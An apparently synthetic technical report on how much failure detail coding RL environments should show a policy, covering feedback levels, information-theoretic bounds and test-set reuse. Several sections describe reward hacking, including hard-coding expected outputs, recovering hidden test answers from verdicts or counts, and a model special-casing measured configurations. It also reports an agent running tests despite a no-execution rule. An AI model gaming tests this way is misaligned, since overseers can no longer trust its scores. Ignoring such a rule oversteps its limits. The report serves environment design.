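# How much failure detail a coding environment should show the model it trains

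## What a coding environment can return after a test run

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks trains language models to write programs. The model, called the policy because it chooses what to write next, receives a task and writes a program. The environment is the software that sets the task, runs the program against tests and computes a number called the reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to make that kind of program more or less likely in future. Many environments also send the policy text about the test run, called execution feedback, so that it can revise its program before the final grading.

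After a test run, a coding environment can return nothing, a bare pass or fail, or more detail, up to a full traceback, which lists the lines of code that were active when an error occurred, along with the error message. More detail makes a fault easier to find and fix, but it can also reveal the expected outputs, which the model can use to pass the tests without solving the task.

### One episode

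Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama models on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. In each episode, the policy reads a problem description and writes a Python program. The environment runs the program on the problem's visible tests (called "public" in the paper), whose inputs and expected outputs the policy may read. If any of them fails, the environment adds a message to the conversation, and the policy writes a new program with the problem, its earlier programs and the earlier messages in view. The loop ends when a program passes every visible test, or after the third attempt. The environment then runs the last program on hidden tests, which the policy is not meant to see. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. The environment also subtracts 0.2 for any response without valid code, a penalty the team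 added after the policy wrote invalid code before the final turn in early runs.

In one episode, the task was to find the largest remainder from dividing one number in a given range by another. The first program got one of four answers wrong, and the environment returned a message showing the four expected values next to the four the program had printed. The second program tried every divisor, and the environment returned only a message that execution took too long. The third program was correct and fast.

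### Six messages about one wrong program

A smaller example makes the levels easier to compare. The task is to return the median of a list of numbers, and the policy submits this:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

The program returns the correct median for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their mean. Suppose the environment has five tests. Three use lists of odd length and pass. The other two use lists of even length and fail, because `median([3,1,2,4])` returns 3 instead of 2.5 and `median([10,20])` returns 20 instead of 15. Both are assertion failures, meaning that the code runs to the end but returns a value the test rejects.

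| Feedback level | Text the policy reads |
| --- | --- |
| No feedback | (nothing) |
| Verdict | `failed` |
| Count | `3 of 5 passed` |
| Assertion message without values | `AssertionError: wrong median for an even-length list` |
| Input, expected and actual output | `input [3, 1, 2, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3` |
| Full traceback | the four lines below |

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "test_median.py", line 14, in test_four_numbers
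    self.assertEqual(median([3, 1, 2, 4]), 2.5, "wrong median for an even-length list")
AssertionError: 3 != 2.5 : wrong median for an even-length list
```

The fourth level depends on whether the test's author included explanatory text. Without it, Python prints only `AssertionError`, and the policy learns only that its program ran and returned something wrong.

Two environments that both return the traceback may also give the policy different information. If the test were the plain statement `assert median([3,1,2,4]) == 2.5`, the traceback would print that line, which contains the input and the right answer, but it would not show that the function returned 3. Gehring and colleagues had this problem with HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises with plain assert statements, and rewrote the statements as calls to Python's `unittest` library so that the messages would include the run-time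 values.

A traceback is also less of a pointer here than its length suggests. As *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) observes, the traceback of an assertion failure names the line of the test, and that line is the same wherever the fault lies. A crash is different. `median([])` would raise an `IndexError`, and its traceback would lead to the `return` line of the submitted program. (An execution trace, the subject of that paper, is something else again: a record of the program's successive states while it runs.)

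Environments in use often mix these levels of detail. The messages Gehring and colleagues use for CodeContests give the input, expected output and actual output for a wrong answer, a stack trace for a crash, and a fixed phrase for a program that runs out of time or memory. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) models its messages on those of the practice site LeetCode, where a crash report gives the error type, the line number and the last input executed. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of obscure programming languages, is among the most detailed. For each of a problem's six tests, its software records the input, the expected output, the actual output, the error type, and the first 1,024 characters of the interpreter's error stream. All of this goes into the next prompt word for word, including the results of tests that passed.

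### The message and the reward

The training algorithm itself can do without the message. In its simplest form it needs one number per attempt, and it works by comparison. For each task the policy produces a group of attempts, called rollouts, and the environment gives each a reward. The group-relative advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the mean reward of its group:

`A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G)`

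where `G` is the number of rollouts in the group. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight median programs, and two pass all the tests and earn 1 while six earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so the two good programs get an advantage of +0.75 and the six bad ones −0.25. If all eight return the upper middle value, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the task. Hübotter and colleagues make this stalling one of their main arguments for using the text of the feedback in training as well as the number.

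The formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that originally also divided the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for dropping the division, because it gives extra weight to tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A single success among eight attempts has an advantage of 0.875 without the division and about 2.6 with it. Gehring and colleagues instead used PPO, an older algorithm that replaces the group mean with a second network's estimate of the expected reward.

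Since message and reward go to different places, a designer can set their detail separately. *RLPF* (2026) describes a reward that depends on how far a failed program got: −0.05 if the response contained no program, 0 if the program did not compile, 0.05 if it did not run successfully, and 0.10 if it ran and gave wrong output. The median program would earn 0.10 on this scale, whatever text the policy did or did not read. Gehring and colleagues tried the opposite combination. They kept the all-or-nothing reward and removed the messages, so that after each attempt the policy read only a request to try again. The 8-billion-parameter model then solved 10.9% of the test problems, against 16.0% when it trained with messages. (The episodes differed in one other way, since without messages the policy always had to write three programs, even if the first passed the visible tests.)

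Papers do not always distinguish execution feedback from reward tests. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on agents that repair whole code repositories, uses "execution-based feedback" for a test that runs once, after the agent has finished, and supplies the reward. In this report's terms, that is a reward test, which gives the policy no execution feedback.

### Which tests produce which

The tests that produce the messages (feedback tests) and the tests that determine the reward (reward tests) can be the same set or two different sets. Gehring and colleagues give two reasons for keeping some tests out of the messages. A short list of visible tests is quicker to run after every attempt, and a policy could copy expected outputs from the messages into its next program. Such a program is hard-coded, meaning that it recognises a test's input and returns the expected output instead of computing the answer.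 For example, a median program that mishandles lists of even length would pass the test for `[3,1,2,4]` if it had an extra line returning 2.5 for that input, but it would still be wrong on nearly every other list of even length.

In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) split the tests differently. They trained an agent to repair bugs in code repositories, and for each task they chose one test that fails on the buggy code and passes after the reference fix. The agent saw messages only from this test and could revise its patch up to five times before the project's full official suite graded the final version. The reward combined the two results. A usable patch earned 0.1 if it failed the chosen test and 0.2 if it passed that test but failed the official suite. Passing both earned 1.0 after revision and 1.5 on the first attempt.

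Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used both arrangements in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*. When they measured how quickly a model finds solutions, they took messages and reward from the visible tests and counted a problem as solved only if the program also passed the hidden tests. When they trained the model, they used every test for both messages and reward, then evaluated the model on different problems.

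| Study | Feedback tests | Reward tests | Tests that decide the reported score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gehring and colleagues | visible | visible and hidden | visible and hidden |
| Tao and colleagues, training | one chosen test | the chosen test and the official suite | official suite, on other tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, search for solutions | visible | visible | visible and hidden |
| Chen and colleagues, training | all | all | tests of unseen problems |

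Designers also choose whether the policy can read the test's source code. In the training runs of Tao and colleagues, the agent could not open the chosen test but did read the output of running it. How well this hides the test depends on the message. If the file `test_median.py` is out of reach and the message is "failed", the policy learns nothing about the file's contents. If the message contains the input `[3, 1, 2, 4]` and the expected value 2.5, it reveals one of the file's tests. Where the designers did not intend this, it is a leak, meaning any route by which the contents of a hidden test or a reference answer reach the policy. Gehring and colleagues, by contrast, put an example test into the task description for MBPP+, another set of short Python exercises. Even a bare verdict on that test would be enough for the policy to identify the input that failed and the correct answer.

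### Why repair has to beat resampling

Self-repair, a model's revision of its own failed program after reading feedback, gives the model extra attempts, which raise the success rate even if the feedback is worthless. Suppose a policy writes a correct program to compute a median 40% of the time. If it resamples after a failure, meaning it writes a new program from the task alone, the chance that at least one of the two programs is correct is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A repair loop that raises success from 40% to 60% on the second attempt is therefore worse than resampling, despite the 20-point gain. The baseline for any claim about feedback is resampling at the same budget.

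*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with drawing the same number of independent samples, counting both first drafts and repairs as programs. With GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, ten drafts with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as independent sampling, and two drafts with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well. The gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent.

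Training can change how repair compares with resampling. Gehring and colleagues allowed three programs per problem. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 11.8% of the CodeContests test problems by resampling and 10.5% by repair. After training with messages, it solved 9.7% by resampling and 16.0% by repair. For the 70-billion-parameter model, repair's advantage over resampling grew from about one percentage point to about ten.

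Resampling has its own weakness, because independent attempts are often similar. On MBPP+, Chen and colleagues found that 77.3% of the failed samples from one model, Qwen3-8B, exactly reproduced the failing output of an earlier sample for the same problem. A policy that has learned to treat the upper middle value as the median may well make the same mistake in all eight attempts.

More recent models seem to do better at repair without special training, though the evidence is imperfect. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared a first program plus up to four rounds of repair with five independent samples on the 164 problems of HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+. Repair did better than resampling for two models, equally well for one and worse for the smallest. Llama 3.3 70B reached 93.3% by repair, using 112,000 tokens, and 90.9% by resampling, using 231,000. But,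 as Arimbur acknowledges, the repair runs always took the model's most likely output, while the resampling runs drew at random. Much of the token saving also probably came from stopping repair at the first success. By Arimbur's counts, the 70B model needed 236 calls for repair, whereas five samples for every problem come to 820. Resampling would also have used far fewer tokens if it had stopped at the first passing program.

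In Arimbur's experiment, the tests that produced the error messages also decided whether a repair had succeeded. Olausson and colleagues likewise did not separate visible tests from hidden ones. A pass rate measured this way cannot distinguish a program that computes the median from one that hard-codes the expected answer, 2.5.

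## How much each kind of message reveals about the fault and about the answer

A policy has to find out what is wrong with its code to repair the median program, but it needs only the test's input and expected output to hard-code 2.5. A message can reveal a lot about the fault and little about the answer, or the reverse, and information theory offers a way to measure both.

### Information about the faulty line

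Muntasir Adnan and Carlos Kuhn, in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, treat the fault as a single unknown line, L, in a program of n lines. The uncertainty about L before any feedback is its entropy, H(L), in bits. If every line is equally suspect, the entropy is log₂ n, so singling out one line among 32 takes 5 bits. The mutual information between L and a message o is the average amount by which the message reduces this uncertainty:

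`I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)`

For one failing test, Adnan and Kuhn compare the verdict b, the returned value y and the execution trace τ. The trace ends with the returned value, and comparing that value with the expected output gives the verdict. The fault therefore affects the verdict only through the value, and the value only through the trace, which gives

`I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)`

Removing detail from a message can reduce the information it carries about the fault but cannot increase it. This follows from the data-processing inequality. A pass/fail verdict has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit.

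A longer median program, correct as written here, shows the inequality at work:

```python
def median(xs):
    ys = sorted(xs)                        # line 1
    mid = len(ys) // 2                     # line 2
    if len(ys) % 2 == 1: return ys[mid]    # line 3
    return (ys[mid-1] + ys[mid]) / 2       # line 4
```

Suppose someone puts a fault into one of the four lines, chosen uniformly at random, so H(L) is 2 bits. An observer who has not seen the altered code runs it on `[3, 1, 2, 4]`, whose median is 2.5.

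| Fault | Verdict | Returned value | What the trace shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line 1 does not sort | failed | 1.5 | `ys` is out of order |
| Line 2 subtracts 1 from `mid` | failed | 1.5 | `mid` is 1 |
| Line 3 tests for even length | failed | 3 | the function returns at line 3 |
| Line 4 returns `ys[mid]` | failed | 3 | line 4 returns a single element |

The verdict is the same in all four cases, so it gives no information about L. The returned value narrows the fault to two lines (1 bit), and the trace identifies the line (2 bits). With the test `[3, 1, 2]` instead, only the program with the fault in line 4 passes, so the verdict gives 0.81 bits on average.

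The same theorem ranks a count of passed tests below a list of each test's verdict, because the count can be computed from the list. With five tests, the count has six possible values and carries at most 2.6 bits, compared with at most 5 for the list. The theorem does not rank a message such as "wrong median for an even-length list", which draws on the test author's knowledge of likely mistakes and may help more than the returned value.

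### What one verdict is worth

Adnan and Kuhn also calculate how little a policy learns from trying edits one at a time. Suppose 1,000 edits are possible, exactly one is right, and all are equally likely. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A verdict carries a full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely, but an edit picked from this list passes with probability 1/1,000. The expected information is

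`−(1/1000)·log₂(1/1000) − (999/1000)·log₂(999/1000) ≈ 0.011 bits`

Suppose a policy is looking for the one correct answer among 1,000 equally likely candidates, and the environment reports only whether each attempt passed. Most of the expected information from the first attempt comes from the rare success. A failure leaves 999 candidates and reduces the uncertainty by only 0.0014 bits. The policy would need about 500 attempts on average, whereas ten verdicts would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates.

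A trained policy assigns some edits a higher probability of being right than others. If it gives an edit a 50% chance, the verdict on that edit provides one bit of information. Verdicts are therefore most useful when the policy can already predict the fault fairly well. Otherwise, Adnan and Kuhn argue, the search needs guidance from the structure of the edits or from richer feedback.

### Information a model can use

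The inequality limits what a trace could contribute, and a model may extract much less. Adnan and Kuhn take this caveat from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the enemy's plans from them, but to anyone else they are noise. Unlike Shannon's measure, usable information can also fall as a message grows, for instance when a long trace distracts the model from the relevant part. In Adnan and Kuhn's repair experiment, a trace of one failing test led to more repairs than traces of all of them.

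Another difficulty is that Adnan and Kuhn state the chain for a fixed program and test, but a fixed deterministic program has only one possible trace on a given input. A policy can read its own program, so with unlimited computing power it could work out the trace and the returned value itself, and would learn nothing from a message containing them. In the four-fault example, the trace gave the observer 2 bits only because the observer had not seen the code.

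A trace therefore helps a real policy mostly by saving it computation. Adnan and Kuhn illustrate this by calculating that a model that simulates each step of a program correctly 98% of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Xu and colleagues' theory allows for this benefit because it treats computation as able to create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for ordinary information.

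### Information about the answer

The expected output, y\*, comes from the test, and no computation on a faulty program is guaranteed to produce it. For a fixed test, y\* is the same wherever the fault lies, so I(L; y\*) = 0, and Adnan and Kuhn's chain uses y\* only to turn y into a verdict. To measure the risk of hard-coding, we have to treat y\* as the unknown instead of L, and this changes which messages reveal the most.

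| Text the policy reads | About the faulty line | About the expected output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `failed` | at most 1 bit | rules out the value the program returned |
| `got 3` | as much as the returned value can show | nothing by itself |
| Trace of the submitted program | the most | nothing by itself |
| `expected 2.5` | nothing by itself | everything |

A trace that leaves out the expected value can be the most useful message about the fault without revealing the answer. The expected value reveals the whole answer and, on its own, does not identify the faulty line.

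Repair uses both kinds of information. Seeing an output of 3 next to an expected 2.5 suggests that the program took one of the middle values when it should have averaged two. The expected output matters most when the policy has misread the task. If it takes the upper middle value as the median of an even-length list, a trace shows every step going as intended, and only the expected 2.5 reveals the mistake. Hiding expected outputs therefore makes repair harder mainly on misread tasks, where Adnan and Kuhn expect traces to help least.

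Hard-coding needs no information about the fault, because the extra line that returns 2.5 leaves the faulty code as it was.

### Twenty hidden answers

A message that omits the expected output can still reveal it over several submissions. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced, and the environment has 20 hidden tests. The policy has the inputs but not the answers, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lists of yes-or-no answers. Instead of solving the task, the policy submits programs that look up each input in a table of guesses.

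If the environment returns a verdict for each test, one submission is enough to reveal every answer. The policy answers "no" everywhere, and the tests that fail are the ones whose answer is "yes".

If the environment returns only the number of tests passed, the policy can again start with "no" everywhere and then change one answer at a time. When the count rises, the new answer is right, and when it falls, the old one was. The first submission and 19 changes reveal 19 answers, and the last can be worked out from the first count, so finding all 20 answers takes at most 20 submissions.

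If the environment returns one verdict for the whole suite, each failure rules out only one possible list of answers. The calculation is the same as for the 1,000 edits but with many more possibilities, and each verdict provides about 0.00002 bits.

| Message after each submission | Possible messages | Submissions that reveal all 20 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict for each test | 1,048,576 | 1 |
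| Number of tests passed | 21 | at most 20 |
| Number of the first failing test | 21 | at most 20 |
| One verdict for the suite | 2 | up to 1,048,575 |

The last figure assumes that the policy starts with no information about the answers. A single verdict hides the answers much less well when the policy's program is nearly correct. If the program is right on at least 18 of the 20 inputs, the policy only has to try changing each answer and each pair of answers, which takes at most 210 further submissions.

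Changing one answer at a time also takes more submissions than necessary. Each count has 21 possible values and carries at most 4.4 bits, so no strategy can guarantee all 20 answers in fewer than five submissions. The problem is equivalent to the board game Mastermind with two colours, and to a puzzle about finding counterfeit coins with a scale. For a long list of n coins, *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) gives the number of weighings needed as about 2n/log₂ n, or roughly 200 for a thousand coins. The formula is exact only in the limit of large n.

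Bare verdicts reveal less when the tests have more than two possible answers, because a failure rules out only one of them. Suppose each answer is a digit from 0 to 9. With a verdict for each test, the policy can try the same digit on all 20 tests at once and needs at most nine submissions, however many tests there are. With a count, changing one answer at a time takes up to 161 submissions. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) reports that the best strategies need far fewer, on the order of n log k / log n for n tests with k possible answers each. With a single verdict for the whole set, there are 10²⁰ possible lists of answers to try. If the answer is a long string or a large number, guessing is impractical with any of these messages. A message that prints the expected output gives away the answer however many values are possible.

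### Reusing a test suite

Statisticians study the same problem in adaptive data analysis, where an analyst queries one dataset repeatedly and chooses each query after seeing the earlier results. In a coding environment, the tests are the dataset, each submission is a query, and the score is the result. Hard-coding is then a form of overfitting, in which a program does well on the tests but badly on new inputs.

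*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examines how many questions a dataset of n random samples can answer accurately. Each question is a request for the population average of some function with values between 0 and 1, and an answer is accurate if it is close to that average. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, n needs to grow only with the logarithm of their number, but if the analyst adapts the questions after seeing exact averages over the dataset, n has to grow in proportion to their number. This is because, as in the 20-test example, an analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset with a number of counting questions proportional to n, and then choose a question for which the dataset's average is far from the population's.

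An attacker does not need to know the inputs, because the submitted program receives them when it runs. The policy could submit programs that answer yes or no by an arbitrary rule, such as whether a checksum of the input is odd. Some would score above one half by chance, and a final program could take a majority vote that gives more weight to the rules that scored well. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) analyses attacks of this type. With yes/no answers, k submissions can raise the score on n tests above its true value by an amount of order √(k/n). With m equally likely answers, the same gain takes at least about m times as many submissions. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the paper's best attack gained about 3% with 5,000 submissions on a test set of 50,000 images.

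Counting the possible messages gives a guarantee in the other direction. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) starts from the assumption that, for any given conclusion fixed in advance, the data are misleading with probability at most β. An analyst who first reads k bits of output could have seen at most 2ᵏ different messages, so the data are misleading about the conclusion the analyst then reaches with probability at most 2ᵏβ, however clever the analyst is.

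Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a version that applies directly to scores. For n independent tests and k bits of messages, the pass rate on the suite differs from the true pass rate by at most

`√((k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))`

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the formula gives these limits:

| Messages before the final submission | Bits, at most | Largest gap between measured and true pass rate |
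| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 4.3 points |
| Ten verdicts for the whole suite | 10 | 7.3 points |
| Ten counts | 100 | 19 points |
| One verdict for each test | 1,000 | 59 points |
| Expected outputs, 3 bits each | 3,000 | no guarantee |

Adding more tests would not help when the model sees a verdict for each test, because the number of bits grows with the number of tests and the limit never falls below 59 points.

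These guarantees depend on two assumptions that coding environments often break. The tests have to be independent random draws from the inputs that matter, but programmers usually pick tests by hand to cover particular cases. The messages also have to be the only way information about the tests reaches the policy, but during training the reward carries some too, because it changes the model's parameters whether or not the policy reads it. The guarantees are also weaker for small test suites. With 20 tests, the formula allows a gap of 30 points before the policy has read anything.

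Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper also describes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that can answer many more questions by revealing less. It uses a training set that the analyst may inspect and a holdout set that the analyst may not. For each question, it compares the averages on the two sets, adding random noise to the comparison. If they are close, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If not, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. For independent samples and functions with values between 0 and 1, the answers remain accurate with high probability until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as the budget grows more slowly than n².

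More detailed scores weaken this kind of protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied leaderboards that rank models by several criteria at once in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* With a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, to keep the best scores accurate. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set has to grow with √k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each time with many random combinations of two models. In each trial, they recorded the largest gap between the best overall score on the reused test data and the same score on held-out data. The 90th percentile of that gap, averaged across the four benchmarks, was 4.1 points when the leaderboard reported only new records in the overall score, and 8.4 points when it reported the scores on each task for any submission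 that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

All these results concern worst cases or deliberate attacks, and ordinary use can be much less harmful. Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. Agents told only whether each attempt beat the best so far did as well on held-out data as agents shown the full score, and neither group overfitted noticeably. When the researchers let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing the examples, because the instructions also changed and some validation sets were smaller.

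Coding environments are more like the one in *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), where the tests are few and a program can recognise them. Three language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics processors, and a new version replaced the old one if it ran faster on a handful of measured configurations. Nobody told the models to game the measurements. Of 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on those configurations, 16 did not gain 5% on a configuration the search had never measured, two of them only because the hardware left no room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.7 gave one program a special path for inputs where a parameter, d, was 2, as it was in every measured configuration. Compared with the starting version, the program ran about eight times faster on those configurations but 10% slower when d was 3.

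## No execution access, bare verdicts and failure counts

An environment can return nothing about its official tests and still let the policy run code. An agent that repairs a software project usually has a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project where it can run programs and write its own tests. "No feedback" can therefore mean that the policy gets no execution results at all, or only those from runs it sets up itself.

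### Repair without running the code

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sandbox helps coding agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, which must then pass official tests the agent has not seen. Three agents attempted the same 200 tasks: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

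The researchers tested each agent under each of five rules. Under the strictest, they told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and they did not install the libraries the project needed. The agent could still read and search the code and run one-line Python commands. Two other rules set limits of one and three test runs, a fourth allowed any number but asked the agent to weigh the cost, and the fifth set no limit. The limits were only requests, and Claude Code started about six test runs per task when asked to do at most one.

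| Tasks solved, out of 200 | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Asked to weigh the cost | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 127 | 125 | 127 | 130 | 131 |
| Codex | 147 | 140 | 142 | 142 | 148 |
| OpenCode | 20 | 31 | 18 | 22 | 20 |

With unlimited execution, Claude Code and Codex together solved five more tasks in 400 attempts than they did without execution, a gain of 1.25 percentage points. Claude Code used about 163,000 tokens per task with unlimited execution, compared with 66,000 without it, and took twice as long. Codex's token use rose by only about 7%.

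These agents seem to have found most bugs by reading. In the tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited the right file more than 95% of the time in each condition. They also finished more than half of all attempts with a single edit, so they had little to correct using test results.

The study doesn't rule out a benefit from execution. With 100 tasks per comparison, Lin and colleagues could establish that the two extremes were within five points of each other in only one of six comparisons. Claude Code also tried to run tests on 34 of the 200 tasks despite the no-execution rule, and some of those attempts produced usable results. When the researchers repeated 100 of the tasks with software blocking test commands, it solved 63, compared with 67 with no limit on execution.

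Memorisation could also explain why the agents did no better with execution. The fixes for these bugs were public on GitHub, and a model trained on a fix has less need to test its own. Lin and colleagues answer that OpenCode's model, which also did no better with execution, finished training before the release of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of the benchmark. But Verified is a selection from the older SWE-bench, so the fixes were already public, and OpenCode solved only 10% of tasks, which left little room for a difference to appear. Their comparison of patches is more persuasive. Codex wrote the same patch under both extremes only 1% of the time and Claude Code 24%, so the agents were mostly not reproducing a memorised fix word for word, though they may have remembered the idea behind it.

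For a weak model, the length of the feedback can matter as much as its content. OpenCode did best when limited to one run. With no limit, test output filled much of its model's 65,000-token context window, and the share of attempts that ended with any patch fell from 75% to 53%.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

An agent with a sandbox can produce much of its own feedback. It can call the function on inputs it chooses, read the returned value or traceback, and print intermediate values. This gives it as much information about the program's behaviour as a detailed failure message would, but the agent still has to work out the correct output from the task description.

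If a policy has misread the task, its test will contain the same mistake as its program. For example, a policy that takes the upper middle value as the median of an even-length list will write `assert median([3, 1, 2, 4]) == 3`, and its faulty program will pass.

Something like this seems common in practice, though not for every agent. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution, and in which it ran tests after its first edit. Claude Code had at least one passing test run in 81% of these tasks, Codex in all of them, and OpenCode in only 11%. These percentages are approximate because the paper's tables disagree about how many such tasks there were. A passing run may also mean little, since the agent may have run an existing test unrelated to the bug.

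Writing more tests does not obviously help agents solve more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on nearly every task and produced 20% more output tokens. It still solved 359 tasks, as it had before, with 27 newly solved tasks offsetting 27 that it no longer solved.

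When told instead not to create test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% fewer tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner read 33% fewer tokens and solved nine fewer tasks. Neither loss was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a true loss of about six points for either model. The agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not of testing in general.

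The agents mostly wrote print statements rather than real tests. On the tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that printed run-time values and five that checked a condition. A printed value does not specify the right answer, so it cannot mislead the agent the way a wrong test can.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured the damage from wrong tests. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests for every problem. If the program failed any of the tests, the model read either a bare verdict or the details of the failure (the input, the output its test expected and the output its program gave), and then revised the program, up to twice. The researchers repeated the procedure with the benchmark's own, correct tests. These are the percentages of problems solved on HumanEval+:

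| Model | First program | Correct tests, verdict | Correct tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 92.7 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

Every model improved when the tests were correct, and failure details helped more than a bare verdict. When the models relied on tests they had written themselves, they all did worse than if they had kept their first programs, and failure details hurt more than a bare verdict did.

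The models were fairly good at predicting outputs, but a single wrong expected output makes a test suite reject a correct program. GPT-4o got 90% of the expected outputs right on HumanEval, but only 59% of its ten-test suites had no errors. When it wrote 20 tests per problem, that share fell to 48%.

A failure is also more likely to be a false alarm when the program is likely to be correct. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's tests rejected correct programs on 33.5% of the problems and faulty ones on 9.8%, so about three failures in four were false alarms. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, the tests rejected correct programs on 32.4% of the problems and faulty ones on 51.8%, so most failures were real. Verdicts from its own tests raised GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench score from 46.0% to 49.1%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 55.8% and the other two models lost between one and three points.

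One HumanEval exercise is to find the largest index at which a list's element is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o's first program was correct, but its test expected 1 for the list `[5, 4, 3, 2, 1]`, where the right answer is 4. After reading the expected 1 and the actual 4, the model rewrote the program to return the first such index instead of the last. When it read a trace of the same run without the expected value, it concluded that the program was right and kept it. Two rounds with such traces changed the four models' HumanEval+ scores by at most two points.

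All four models date from 2024, and newer ones probably write more accurate tests. A shared misreading would still be a problem, because calculating more carefully does not correct a wrong idea of what the task requires.

### What a policy can do with "failed"

A bare verdict from the official tests avoids most of these false alarms. If the tests are sound, a failure means the program is wrong, but it doesn't show where or why. Suppose the policy submits the median program that returns `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` and gets back `failed`.

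When its program for computing a median fails, the model can reread the task and check the program against each requirement. This may be enough if it knows the definition of a median and only forgot the case of even length. It can also list the program's assumptions (that the list is not empty, contains only numbers and has a single middle element) and question each one. If it has a sandbox, it can run the program on an empty list or on four numbers and judge whether the result makes sense. Or it can start again with another method, which makes repair much the same as resampling.

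A bare verdict does not show which of the possible repairs is right, so the policy's choice depends on what it already knows about likely mistakes. Adnan and Kuhn, whose repair experiment in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* includes hidden tests that report only failure, note that a long enough series of verdicts can identify the right repair.

A passing verdict is also useful, because the policy can then stop revising. In the experiment by Chen, Tao and colleagues, the models revised only programs that had failed, so correct programs were left unchanged as long as the tests were correct. This helps explain why, on HumanEval+, verdicts from correct tests produced between half and nine tenths of the improvement that full details did. Some of that improvement would have come from the extra attempts alone, but the experiment has no resampling baseline to measure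 how much.

In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) tested an even plainer message: "The code is wrong. Please fix it." They gave models Python programs with known faults and one attempt to repair each. GPT-4o repaired 57.5% of the programs with only this message and 60.4% when it read the test output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 62.5% and 66.6%, respectively.

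GPT-4o benefited from test output only on the harder problems. On functions taken from real projects, it repaired 42.1% with test output and 35.7% with the plain message. On HumanEval, it did slightly better with the plain message, at 79.3% against 78.7%, probably because a prompt to try again is often enough for a model to solve an easy exercise.

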